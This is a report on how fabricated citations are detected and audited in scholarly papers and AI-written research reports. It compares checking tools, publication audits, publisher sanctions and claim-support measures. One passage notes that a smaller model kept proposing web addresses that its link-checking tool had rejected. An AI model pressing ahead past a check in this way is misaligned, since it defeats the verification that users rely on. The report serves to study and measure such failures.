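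A better method is to have ordinary software settle the clear cases and send only the uncertain ones to a model. With Sonnet 4.6 in the second stage, this caught 99 per cent of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of the sound ones. Kim and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on performance because they developed the first-stage software alongside the test.

In careful use, a person makes the final decision. For its 2026 meeting, the machine learning conference ICLR (2026) had at least three people look at each paper with flagged references. One false alarm was a paper whose non-English title the authors had translated. ACL (2026), a language processing conference, also had experts confirm every flag.

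Hallucinator gives its user a link to Google Scholar, which covers more than any other database but blocks automated queries. But Stringhini and Blackburn found that Google Scholar lists some false references, with no text attached, because AI-written papers have cited them. *RefVerifier* guards against this by fetching the full text and comparing the title on its first page with the reference.

### Five tools on the same references

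In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (July 2026), Badalova and Mayr ran five free tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33. The problems were wrong authors, titles, venues, identifiers or publication status, and works they couldn't trace, so the test mixes fabricated and corrupted references.

| Tool | Main databases | Problems caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
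|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP, ACL Anthology | 32 | 36 | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, DBLP, PubMed and others | 29 | 28 | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | Semantic Scholar, Crossref, DBLP, OpenAlex | 24 | 53 | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | local copies of ACL Anthology, arXiv, DBLP | 18 | 20 | 55% | 28% |

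RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problems. HalRef flagged sound references about as often as faulty ones, so its flags didn't help tell them apart in this test. HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one group of conferences, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

The ranking of these checkers also depends on what counts as a false reference. When Kim and colleagues stopped treating real works with wrong details as false, a different checker came first in their test. Russinovich and colleagues count only nonexistent works and badly wrong author lists as false, not wrong years, wrong venues or small differences in names.

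### When false references are rare

A third of the references in Badalova and Mayr's test had problems. Russinovich and colleagues found rates usually below 1 per cent in the conference papers they scanned, so a flag from the same checker is more likely to be a false alarm in those papers.

Suppose 0.5 per cent of 10,000 references are false. That makes 50 false references and 9,950 sound ones. With the rates from the test, RefChecker would catch about 48 of the 50 and also flag about 5,045 of the sound ones. Of some 5,090 flags, then, only about 1 in 100 would be right. In general:

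share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × false share) ÷ (sensitivity × false share + false alarm rate × sound share)

About 1 in 100 flags from HalluCiteChecker, CheckIfExist and Hallucinator would also be correct, despite the tools' different error rates. When false references are this rare, the share of correct flags depends almost entirely on the ratio of sensitivity to false alarm rate, which is close to two for all four tools. Catching more false references hardly raises that share if false alarms rise in proportion. In a single paper with 60 references, RefChecker would flag about 30, and most such papers would contain no false reference.

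Reports written by a language model may have a much higher share of false references than journal articles. Bernstein and colleagues counted 7 per cent of the references in ChatGPT-5's answers as fabricated. At that rate, about 1 in 8 of the references RefChecker flags would be false. RefChecker is therefore more useful for screening a chatbot's answer than for screening a journal.

However, the test probably exaggerates false alarms. Its 71 sound references come from only three documents, so one badly parsed file could account for many of the errors. One document supplied 26 of the 33 problems, and its sound references may also have been carelessly written or hard to find. The false alarm rate also depends on whether warnings count as flags. In the RefChecker run on 26 references, it was 73 per cent with warnings included and zero with errors only. Chance alone can't explain the result,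 because RefChecker's rate would still lie between about 39 and 62 per cent if the 71 references were independent.

Stringhini and Blackburn found a far lower false alarm rate for Hallucinator on a larger set. They ran it on 50 papers from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which the company GPTZero had already found false references. The program checked 2,649 references and flagged 172. They checked the flagged references by hand and judged 107 to be false, including 36 that GPTZero had not reported. The other 65 were false alarms, about 2.6 per cent of the sound references, compared with 39 per cent in Badalova and Mayr's test. Parsing errors caused 32 of the false alarms, mismatched author lists caused 23, and missing database records caused 10.

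The false alarm rate of 2.6 per cent may be too low, because the developers judged their own tool's flags and machine learning papers are easy to find in the databases it searches. If the rate is right and the tool catches about 96 per cent of false references, as it did for GPTZero's list, about 1 flag in 6 would be correct when 0.5 per cent of references are false. RefChecker's results on conference papers also suggest fewer false alarms than the test does. If RefChecker labels fewer than 1 per cent of all references as likely false under its strict definition, its false alarm rate for that label can't be much above 1 per cent.

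An ordinary reference list probably produces far fewer false alarms than Badalova and Mayr's test, though a list full of books, reports and regional journals may come closer to that test's rate. Even with the better figures, most flags in published papers are wrong. Kim and colleagues found much the same for language models working without databases. When 2 per cent of references were false, between 1 in 6 and 1 in 10 of the best models' flags were correct, and fewer than 1 in 35 of the worst models' flags were. A flag is a reason to look the work up, but at these rates it is poor grounds for accusing an author.

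### Web addresses

Deep research agents cite many web pages that have no entry in a scholarly database. A program can check these pages by requesting each address and reading the status code the server returns. A code of 200 means the server delivered a page, and 404 means it found none. If the page is missing, the program looks it up in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. A saved copy shows that the address once led to a real page, and if there is none, the address may never have existed.

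*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) applied this method to ten AI systems' answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 per cent of the web addresses were dead, and 3 to 13 per cent were both dead and never archived. Rao and colleagues treat the addresses in the second group as invented.

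Two deep research agents had a combined rate of 10.7 per cent likely invented addresses, compared with 4.8 per cent for eight models that ran a simpler search, mostly because of Google's agent. It supplied almost three quarters of the two agents' addresses and had a rate of 13.3 per cent. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 per cent, lower than six of the eight simpler systems. Google's agent also cited the most addresses, with 113 per question, compared with 41 for OpenAI's.

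Rao and colleagues then gave three models a checking tool, urlhealth, to use while answering 435 questions. It labels each web address as live, dead, likely invented or unknown, so that the model can replace bad ones. The share of addresses that did not resolve fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller OpenAI model gained much less from the tool. It kept proposing addresses that the tool had rejected, and 7.5 per cent of its final addresses were not live.

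Those low figures leave out the addresses labelled unknown, which made up 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Many websites refuse requests from programs, with codes such as 403 (access refused) or 429 (too many requests). Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown addresses from an earlier run in a real browser and found that 89 per cent were live or belonged to working sites that blocked access, while 11 per cent were dead. If the same proportions held after correction, the true share of dead links would be nearer 1.5 to 3 per cent, still a large improvement for GPT-5.1 and Gemini. The checker still has to confirm that a live address leads to the cited page.

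### Gaps in the archive

The Wayback Machine doesn't hold every page that has existed. When a real page has gone offline without leaving a copy, the method counts its address as invented:

counted as invented = truly invented + (1 − archive coverage) × real pages now dead

For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1 per cent of addresses were dead, and 6.6 per cent were dead but archived. If the archive held 65 per cent of dead pages that had once existed, those figures would be consistent with the agent having invented no addresses. For Google's agent, 18.5 per cent of addresses were dead, and 5.2 per cent were dead but archived. Under the same assumption about the archive, about 10 per cent of its addresses would be invented. The difference between the two agents' rates of invented addresses therefore looks more secure than either rate.

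Rao and colleagues call their estimates conservative lower bounds, while acknowledging that missing archive copies inflate the count of invented addresses. Their case for a lower bound is weak. They excluded addresses that returned a 403 code, but their own browser test found that 99.7 per cent of these belonged to working sites, so the exclusion left out very few dead links. Their main count also treated 429 codes and failed connections as dead, although the browser test found that nearly all the addresses with 429 codes and about half of those with failed connections were live or merely blocked. The count of invented addresses can also be too low, because the archive sometimes saves a site's error page, which makes an invented address look as if it had once been real, but Rao and colleagues think this is rare.

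The Wayback Machine's gaps in news coverage have grown. Nieman Lab's *Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet* counted 1.2 million snapshots of 100 news homepages from January to mid-May 2025, but only 148,628 from mid-May to the start of October. The count covers only homepages. Publishers have also begun to block the archive, including The New York Times since late 2025, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reported that 23 major news sites and Reddit were blocking the archive's crawler by April 2026.

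The Guardian still allows the crawler but excludes its articles from the interface that programs use to query the archive. A tool like urlhealth could therefore label a deleted Guardian article as likely invented even if the archive had a copy. A missing copy is now weak evidence that a dead link to a news site was invented, so a checker should search for the headline and author before calling the source false.

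## False references in published papers

Several research groups have checked whether the references in published papers exist, in samples ranging from a few thousand conference papers to millions of biomedical articles. They agree that false references became much more common between 2023 and 2026, but the rates they report for articles in the same biomedical archive differ by a factor of about twenty.

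### Biomedical articles

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published the best-known audit as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces the letter at length. The team scanned 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical articles. The papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked only the roughly 97.1 million (77 per cent) that carried a PubMed number.

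The program looked up each number and compared its record with the details printed in the paper. Filters removed mismatches caused by parsing errors, and a language model set aside references that had only shortened or reworded a real title. The program then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classified a reference as fabricated if the title was missing from all four, and as an ordinary reference error if the title appeared under another number.

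Topaz and colleagues counted 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one was one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026, a tenfold rise overall. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a twelvefold rise in a different measure, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

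Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries by hand and put the program's precision at 91 per cent, so about 3,700 of the 4,046 entries are probably fabricated. The sample could not show how many fabricated references the program missed.

Most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from a research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports 2,564 such papers and 246 with three or more. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types. The letter highlights a 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery, in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Each fabricated reference suited the paper's narrow subject and used the names of real urologists.

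### An estimate that labels no single reference

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, extracted 111 million references from the preprint servers arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law), and from a 10 per cent sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. Their program searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and corrected badly extracted titles, which left 1.54 per cent unmatched. A search of Google Scholar found some of those. The researchers did not try to decide whether any particular reference was fabricated.

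Some real references always fail a search like this. The share that failed was fairly steady until late 2022 and then climbed, so Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier share as the ordinary error rate and the increase as the work of language models. In simplified form:

estimated false references = (unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models) × number of references

By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, 1.91 per cent on SSRN and 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central. That came to about 12,700 false references in one month, 8,140 of them in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 false references for all of 2025, assuming the trend continued to December.

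The estimate depends on the ordinary error rate staying the same. If authors began to cite more sources that no database covers, the method would count those as false. Zhao and colleagues have evidence that language models are involved. Fields on arXiv whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing have a larger excess of false references, with a moderate correlation of 0.44, and the same pattern holds for individual papers. The method also misses some false references. It accepts a real title with invented authors, and an invented title if Google Scholar lists several papers citing it.

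Both audits date the sharpest increase to mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Topaz and colleagues offer the 100 to 200 days between submitting a biomedical paper and publishing it as an explanation for the delay. That can't be the whole explanation, because the steepest growth on preprint servers, where papers don't have to wait for journal publication, also began in 2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the increase came later because AI search and research assistants, which produce citations automatically, arrived after ChatGPT.

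### Computer science conferences

Several groups have audited papers published at computer science conferences. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from six language-processing conferences held in 2024 and 2025 (two each of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). They kept only references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, because both are well catalogued, and searched for the titles. This left 4,104 possible false references in 2,950 papers, which they checked by hand, stopping at the first false reference in each paper. They counted a reference as false if they could not find the work, or if the closest real one differed in at least two key details.

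They found 20 affected papers in 2024 (0.28 per cent) and 275 in 2025 (2.59 per cent). Of the 275, 154 were at EMNLP, the last meeting of 2025, where they made up 3.7 per cent of papers. About two thirds of the affected papers had one or two candidate false references. Only 5 per cent of papers with one candidate really had a false reference, compared with 61 per cent of papers with four and all ten papers with nine or more.

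Russinovich and colleagues ran their tool RefChecker on the final versions of papers from three machine learning conferences and USENIX Security, a computer security conference. They report that roughly one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two likely false references. A few papers had five or more, and some award-winning papers were affected too.

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, reported a much lower figure for NeurIPS. For *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the conference's papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the company's staff confirmed 100 false references in 53 papers, about 1 per cent of those accepted. GPTZero gains from publicising a problem that its product detects, but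 its count is more likely too low than too high, because Stringhini and Blackburn found 36 more false references in 50 of the affected papers.

Other audits of computing papers report similar figures. Denny and colleagues found 3 false references in the 2025 proceedings of the main computing education symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, affecting 2.3 per cent of that year's papers. Tay cites *GhostCite*'s figure of 1.07 per cent for 56,381 papers on AI and security published between 2020 and 2025.

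### Why the rates disagree

| Audit | Papers | Counted as false if | Confirmed by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, early 2026 | PubMed number doesn't fit and title is in no database | software, with a hand-checked sample | 0.36% of papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | title unmatched, beyond the earlier rate | no verdict on single references | 0.27% of references |
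| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv, August 2025 | same | same | 0.39% of references |
| İlter | 50 arXiv surveys, late 2025 to January 2026 | no work fits the title and authors | one researcher with an AI assistant | 0.14% of references |
| Sakai and colleagues | EMNLP 2025 | no work found, or two key details wrong | the researchers | 3.7% of papers |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | no work found, or author list badly wrong | software with web search | about 5% of papers, with two or more |
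| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | searches, databases and links can't verify it | company staff | about 1% of papers |
| Denny and colleagues | Computing education symposium 2026 | some detail provably false | two researchers | 2.3% of papers |

Some of the disagreement arises only because some estimates count false references and others count papers that contain at least one. A paper with 50 references has 50 chances to include a false one, so several per cent of papers can contain one even when well below 1 per cent of references are false.

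The gap in biomedicine remains after the units are converted. At the end of 2025, Topaz and colleagues were finding fabrications in about 0.013 per cent of the references they checked, while Zhao and colleagues put the excess at 0.27 per cent that August. Badalova and Mayr's comparison of the methods notes that Topaz and colleagues start from a reference's identifier, while Zhao and colleagues start from its title. A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so a fabricated reference could enter Topaz and colleagues' audit only if it carried another article's number or one that PubMed never issued. References with no number fell into the 23 per cent that the audit excluded. Topaz and colleagues describe that group as mostly websites, books and reports, but most fabricated references would be expected to fall there too, so their count is best read as a minimum.

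A title search includes references without numbers, but it relies on the assumption about the ordinary error rate. İlter's audit offers a rough test of that assumption. It found 13 fabricated references, 0.14 per cent of those it could check in arXiv surveys of language models. This is about a third of the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv as a whole, although people who write such surveys probably use language models more than most, which might suggest a higher rate. But 11 of the 13 were in two papers, so another sample of 50 surveys could easily give a rate several times higher or lower. The title-based estimates may be too high by a small factor, but a twentyfold error seems unlikely.

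Russinovich and colleagues' figure for NeurIPS is about five times the other one, even though they count only papers with at least two false references. Their count includes references to real works with badly wrong author lists. They also rely on software for the final label, so false alarms could also raise the figure. NeurIPS papers in Stringhini and Blackburn's set averaged 53 references. If RefChecker wrongly labelled 0.5 per cent of sound references, independently of each other, about 3 per cent of papers of that length would reach two false labels by chance. Such false alarms would not explain why the rate rose at several conferences after the release of ChatGPT, but they could account for a good part of the 5 per cent.

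### Causes and consequences

An audit can show that a cited work can't be found, but usually not how the reference got into the paper. Topaz and colleagues list three possible sources: careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications. They found two authors who co-wrote 11 papers published in one surgical journal in 2025. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria.

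Authors can also copy a false reference from a source they trust. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from ACL 2024. No such paper exists, yet more than one paper cites it. Ansari traced one false NeurIPS reference to the first version of another group's preprint. He thinks a language model learned it there and repeated it, but the NeurIPS authors could equally have copied it from the preprint.

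İlter found the same two invented co-authors on different entries in one paper, and stock name pairs such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa" in another. These patterns make an honest mistake less plausible, though İlter does not name a cause. The evidence that language models are responsible is much stronger for false references across the literature as a whole than for any single one. Across the literature, both the timing and the link with AI-assisted writing support that explanation.

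None of the audits examined whether the false references changed a paper's findings. The effect must depend on the kind of paper. One false reference in the introduction of an experimental paper doesn't affect its measurements. A review has only its sources to support its conclusions, and Topaz and colleagues found a higher rate of false references in reviews. A reader of the urology paper with 18 fabricated references has little reason to believe its account of the evidence. Most affected papers have only one or two false references among dozens. These are harder to judge, because someone would have to read each paper to see what the false reference was supposed to support.

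### How they got past reviewers

Three to five experts reviewed each of the NeurIPS papers, but some of the references they passed look absurd when read on their own. Ansari found one by "John Smith and Jane Doe" and another by "Firstname Lastname and Others" with a note that the web address was "to be updated". Such placeholders were rare. Ansari classed 66 of the 100 false references as complete inventions, many with titles that suited the field, and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. In four, the main problem was a working identifier that belonged to another paper, so a reviewer who only clicked the link would have found a real article.

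Reviewers mainly judge a paper's argument and results, and they aren't normally expected to check that each reference exists. Sakai and colleagues also blame the workload. Submissions have grown faster than the supply of qualified reviewers, who often get papers outside their specialism and can have their own submissions rejected if their reviews are late. The median paper that Sakai and colleagues audited had 39 references. If one or two are false, looking up a handful will usually miss them, and only a reader who knows the subject of the false reference very well is likely to notice.

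ACL's chairs say that reviewers for the 2026 meeting found many nonexistent references and that those submissions were rejected. The final check still found more than 100 accepted papers with false references.

Zhao and colleagues measured how many false references existing safeguards catch. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators reject have 4.5 times the rate of false references of those they accept, probably because manuscripts with false references tend to have other faults too. Even so, an estimated 78.8 per cent of false references get through moderation. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3 per cent of the false references were still there. Rates were clearly lower in the top tenth of journals by standing and clearly higher in the bottom tenth, with no steady trend in between.

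*GhostCite* surveyed 97 researchers, and 41.5 per cent said they copied ready-made reference records without checking them. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 per cent of the published papers his team flagged had not been corrected.

### Sanctions

ACL's chairs rejected all 100-odd accepted papers that cited nonexistent sources, although some authors had probably booked travel. The chairs hold authors responsible for confirming that every cited source exists, and they treat a nonexistent reference as a breach of publication ethics whether a person or a language model wrote it. ACL's executive later required the affected papers to go through the normal resubmission process.

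arXiv announced a penalty for authors in May 2026. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, posted the rule on X, and FlowingData (2026) reprinted it. Authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output, such as false references or leftover remarks from the model. After that, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will.

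arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier (2026) in July. The peer-review requirement applies in "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically ends after three papers. All co-authors normally share responsibility if they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave the main penalty to the collaboration and might suspend only the person who posted the paper.

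Other conferences have similar rules. ICLR treats false references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them. EMNLP may reject a paper for a single unverifiable reference and bar its authors from the 2026 and 2027 meetings, according to GPTZero, which supplies the checking software.

Dietterich supports the ban because, if authors did not check the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". A false reference is easy to prove, but a reader may be unable to detect an invented number in a results table, so the reference is evidence of how much care the authors took elsewhere. ACL's chairs add that false references spread once published. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the research integrity specialist Anna Abalkina supports the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills and notes that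 authors can appeal.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts in the same article that arXiv can enforce it. Staff would have to judge each case and answer each appeal, and if they pursue only a few, the risk of punishment may be too small to change anyone's behaviour. Research by Zhao and colleagues supports his doubt. They found that the share of arXiv papers with a small proportion of unmatched references had risen by 3.6 percentage points. With more than 30,000 submissions a month, that would mean roughly a thousand cases.

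In a paper ACL published in the proceedings of the same 2026 meeting, Sakai and colleagues object to penalties on principle. They point out that authors may have taken a false entry from a contaminated database, and that reviewers accepted the affected papers for their substance. They would give authors a checking tool before submission and ask for corrections when only a few references are wrong. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, mocks the view that false references are not necessarily a big deal. She takes it to mean that machine learning researchers don't take their own field seriously.

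The contaminated databases are a better argument against arXiv's rule than against ACL's. ACL penalises authors for not opening the source, even if they copied the false entry from Google Scholar. arXiv's rule requires proof that the authors did not check a language model's output, and a false reference alone does not prove that they used one. A model's remarks to its user left in the paper, which Dietterich also lists, are much better evidence that they did.

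## Checking that the source supports the claim

The audits of published papers looked for false references, so they would have missed misattributed claims. Finding those takes a support check.

### From a report to a verdict

The checker first splits the report into claims. For *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which uses a set of 50 report-writing tasks, people did this by hand for two reports and found 728 claims. They split sentences that made several claims and replaced each pronoun with what it stood for, so that every claim made sense alone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, found about 91 per cent of those claims.

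Some claims without a source don't need one, such as a summary of an earlier section or a piece of common knowledge, but others do. Han and colleagues check only claims that have a citation or depend on one elsewhere in the report. GPT-5-mini was less good at identifying these claims, scoring 79 out of a possible 100.

Next, the checker assigns citations to each claim. In one example from Han and colleagues, a report cites a source for the claim that a type of solar cell has passed 45 per cent efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence attributes the increase to layers of different materials, and the next paragraph says that higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need. Neither claim has a citation. The checker uses a model to identify which earlier sentence each claim depends on, and gives both claims that sentence's citation. A further claim, that the panels can withstand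 a Category 4 hurricane, does not depend on any earlier sentence, so it remains without a source.

In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, 37.5 per cent of the checkable claims had no citation of their own. Tracing citations back for these claims raised the share that the program could check from 62.5 to about 91 per cent. According to Han and colleagues, another test, DeepScholar-Bench, collects the citations within a fixed distance of the claim. When they tried this method, a wide window found up to 93 per cent of the right citations but also many irrelevant ones. About 71 per cent of the citations the model chose were right.

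An inherited citation can make a claim fail unfairly. For example, a source on laboratory efficiency may not cover land, so a claim about land that inherits this citation would fail, even if the writer meant it as an inference and never credited it to the source. Onweller and colleagues' rule for citations at the end of a passage probably produces some failures of this kind.

The checker then fetches the source. The page may have changed since the agent read it, or it may be behind a paywall. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* avoids both problems by using the text that the agents retrieved, which is preserved in their logs. Someone checking a finished report usually doesn't have these logs. If the source won't open, the checker should mark the claim as unchecked. *CompareDR* instructs its model judge to do this, but an audit of the results found that the judge had still lowered some scores because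 a source was inaccessible.

In a long source, the checker also has to find the relevant passage. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses one model call to find the passage closest to the claim and another to compare the two. Han and colleagues split each document into blocks of roughly 750 words and give the judge only the most relevant ones. This reduced the cost by almost three quarters, but the judge's score fell from 92 to 87 out of 100. If the search picks the wrong block, the judge will find no support for a claim that the source supports.

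The last step is the verdict, and four are useful:

- **Supported.** The source contains everything in the claim, including its conditions and numbers.
- **Partly supported.** Li and colleagues describe a report by OpenAI's agent that credited a training method to "Kulkarni et al." The cited paper describes the method, but none of its authors has that name.
- **Contradicted.** The invented study by Osei found that naps quickened nurses' reactions, so it would contradict a report that cited it for slower ones.
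- **Not found.** *CompareDR* describes a Gemini report that gave operating temperatures for removing alcohol from wine with a spinning cone column. It cited a study of a different process, which has no moving parts and runs under other conditions. The study doesn't show that the temperatures are wrong, only that they came from somewhere else.

A contradicted claim is probably false, while a claim that the source doesn't mention may be true and need only a better citation. Many automated checks put both in the same category. Onweller and colleagues, for example, score a claim-source pair 1 if the source supports the claim or is consistent with it, and 0 if the source contradicts it, lacks the relevant facts or leaves the judge uncertain.

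### Precision and coverage

Two measures summarise the verdicts for a whole report. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, define them as follows:

citation precision = pairs in which the source fully or partly supports the claim ÷ all claim-source pairs

claim coverage = claims that their cited sources fully support ÷ all claims that need a source

Most researchers call the second measure citation recall. The name "claim coverage" avoids confusion with the recall, or sensitivity, of a check.

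If both studies in the passage about nurses' naps are real but Osei never recorded how the nurses slept the next day, three of the four pairs pass: errors with Harlow, errors with Osei, and reactions with Osei. Citation precision is 3 ÷ 4, or 75 per cent. Coverage is 2 ÷ 4, or 50 per cent, because only the claims about errors and reactions have full support. The source cited for the claim about sleep doesn't support it, and the claim about safer care has no source.

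If the writer deletes the citation after the claim about sleep, precision rises to 100 per cent and coverage stays at 50 per cent, although the report is no better supported than before. A report can therefore have high precision because it cites very little, so a reader needs both figures.

Both measures also depend on small choices. If the checker treats the sentence about safety as the report's own conclusion, which needs no citation, coverage is 2 ÷ 3, or 67 per cent. Hwang and colleagues work out precision for each claim and then average over claims, so that a claim with many citations doesn't dominate the result. This gives 67 per cent in the example instead of 75.

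The two measures can differ widely. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* calculates both for AI-Q, Nvidia's open-source deep research agent, on 50 questions. AI-Q's precision was 88 per cent and its coverage 65 per cent, so most of its citations were sound, but about a third of the sentences that needed support didn't have it.

### How often people misquote their sources

Human-written papers provide a baseline for error rates. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations in medical papers against their sources. A quotation here means any statement credited to a source, whether or not it repeats the source's words. They estimate that 16.9 per cent of quotations were wrong in some way, with major errors in 8.0 per cent and minor errors in 7.8 per cent. A major error usually means that the source did not support the statement at all. For example, one paper stated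 that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but the source never mentioned the condition.

The total also includes secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review for a finding from another study. These made up 5.3 per cent in the studies that counted them. Many would pass a support check, because the cited review does contain the finding. The human rate comparable to an agent's support rate is therefore between 83 per cent, if every error counts, and 92 per cent, if only major errors do.

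Baethge and Jergas found no improvement in quotation accuracy between the 1980s and 2022. Their average error rate is fairly precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 14 to 20 per cent, but results vary so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5 to 46 per cent. The average may be too low. For 22 of the studies, they had to estimate the number of quotations from the number of references, and those studies had an error rate of 12.7 per cent, against 21.5 per cent in the others.

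Few of the 46 studies looked at review articles, the closest human equivalent of an AI-written research report. Nearly every sentence of a review depends on a citation, whereas an original study may cite other work mostly for background. I would therefore treat the baseline as only a rough guide.

### How often agents do

Onweller and colleagues (May 2026) had 14 language models write cited reports with the same search tools. For 12 of the 14, more than 94 per cent of links worked. For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the cited page was on the right topic more than 80 per cent of the time. But the page supported the claim less often, from 39 per cent of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was clearest for GPT-5.4, where 100 per cent of links worked and 94 per cent of cited pages were on topic, but only 48 per cent supported the claim. The three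 openly available models did worse, at 24 to 51 per cent, and often failed to produce a cited report at all.

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) for two of the models. The table shows the percentage of pairs that passed the support check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
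| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

They attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has read more pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. The links still worked and the cited pages were still on topic almost as often, so a reader who only clicked through the citations would not have noticed the decline.

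There are reasons to doubt the size of these effects. The scoring is strict. A pair fails if the judge is uncertain, and a claim with one unsupported detail can score the same as one with no support. The judge may also have seen too little of each source. For the topic score, Onweller and colleagues cut the source text to 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. They don't mention a limit for the support score, but if the same cut applied, any fact further down a long page would have counted as missing. The opening of a page usually shows its topic but often doesn't include a particular figure, so the cut alone could produce high topic scores and low support scores. The cut would explain the decline with more searching only if longer searches led to longer pages or to details deeper within them.

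The samples behind the table also look small. Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of pairs at each limit, but 78.6 per cent matches 11 out of 14, or a multiple such as 22 out of 28. If there were only 14 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 92 per cent. The result at 150 calls fits 20 out of 120, a larger sample, but all of those pairs could come from a few reports. In the main comparison, the percentages of successful runs fit 30 runs per model, although the paper describes 130 questions.

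GPT-5.4's fall from 79 to 17 per cent depends heavily on the first and last rows, since it lost only 9 points between 10 and 100 calls. An agent limited to two calls also writes a different kind of report, probably with fewer claims, which stay closer to what the sources say. Still, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell at almost every step, and both models ended well below where they started, so I think more searching probably did make their sources less likely to support their claims. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the companies have since released newer models.

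Li and colleagues found that making few searches doesn't guarantee good support either. In July 2025 they collected reports on 100 academic topics from the deep research agents of OpenAI and Google. They also gave the underlying models a simple search tool, which each could call at most five times. The sources cited by OpenAI's agent, which runs on the company's o3 model, supported 79 per cent of its cited statements, compared with 31 per cent for o3 with the search tool. For Google, the figures were 73 per cent for the agent and 59 per cent for its model. A company can evidently improve support a lot by building a better system around the same model.

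### Comparing the measurements

| Measurement | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas, medical papers | a quotation with no error | 83% |
| Li and colleagues, OpenAI's agent | a cited statement consistent with its source | 79% |
| Li and colleagues, Google's agent | same | 73% |
| Onweller and colleagues, 11 models from large companies | a claim-source pair with the facts supported | 39–77% |
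| *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, AI-Q | a sentence needing support that its citations fully support | 59% |
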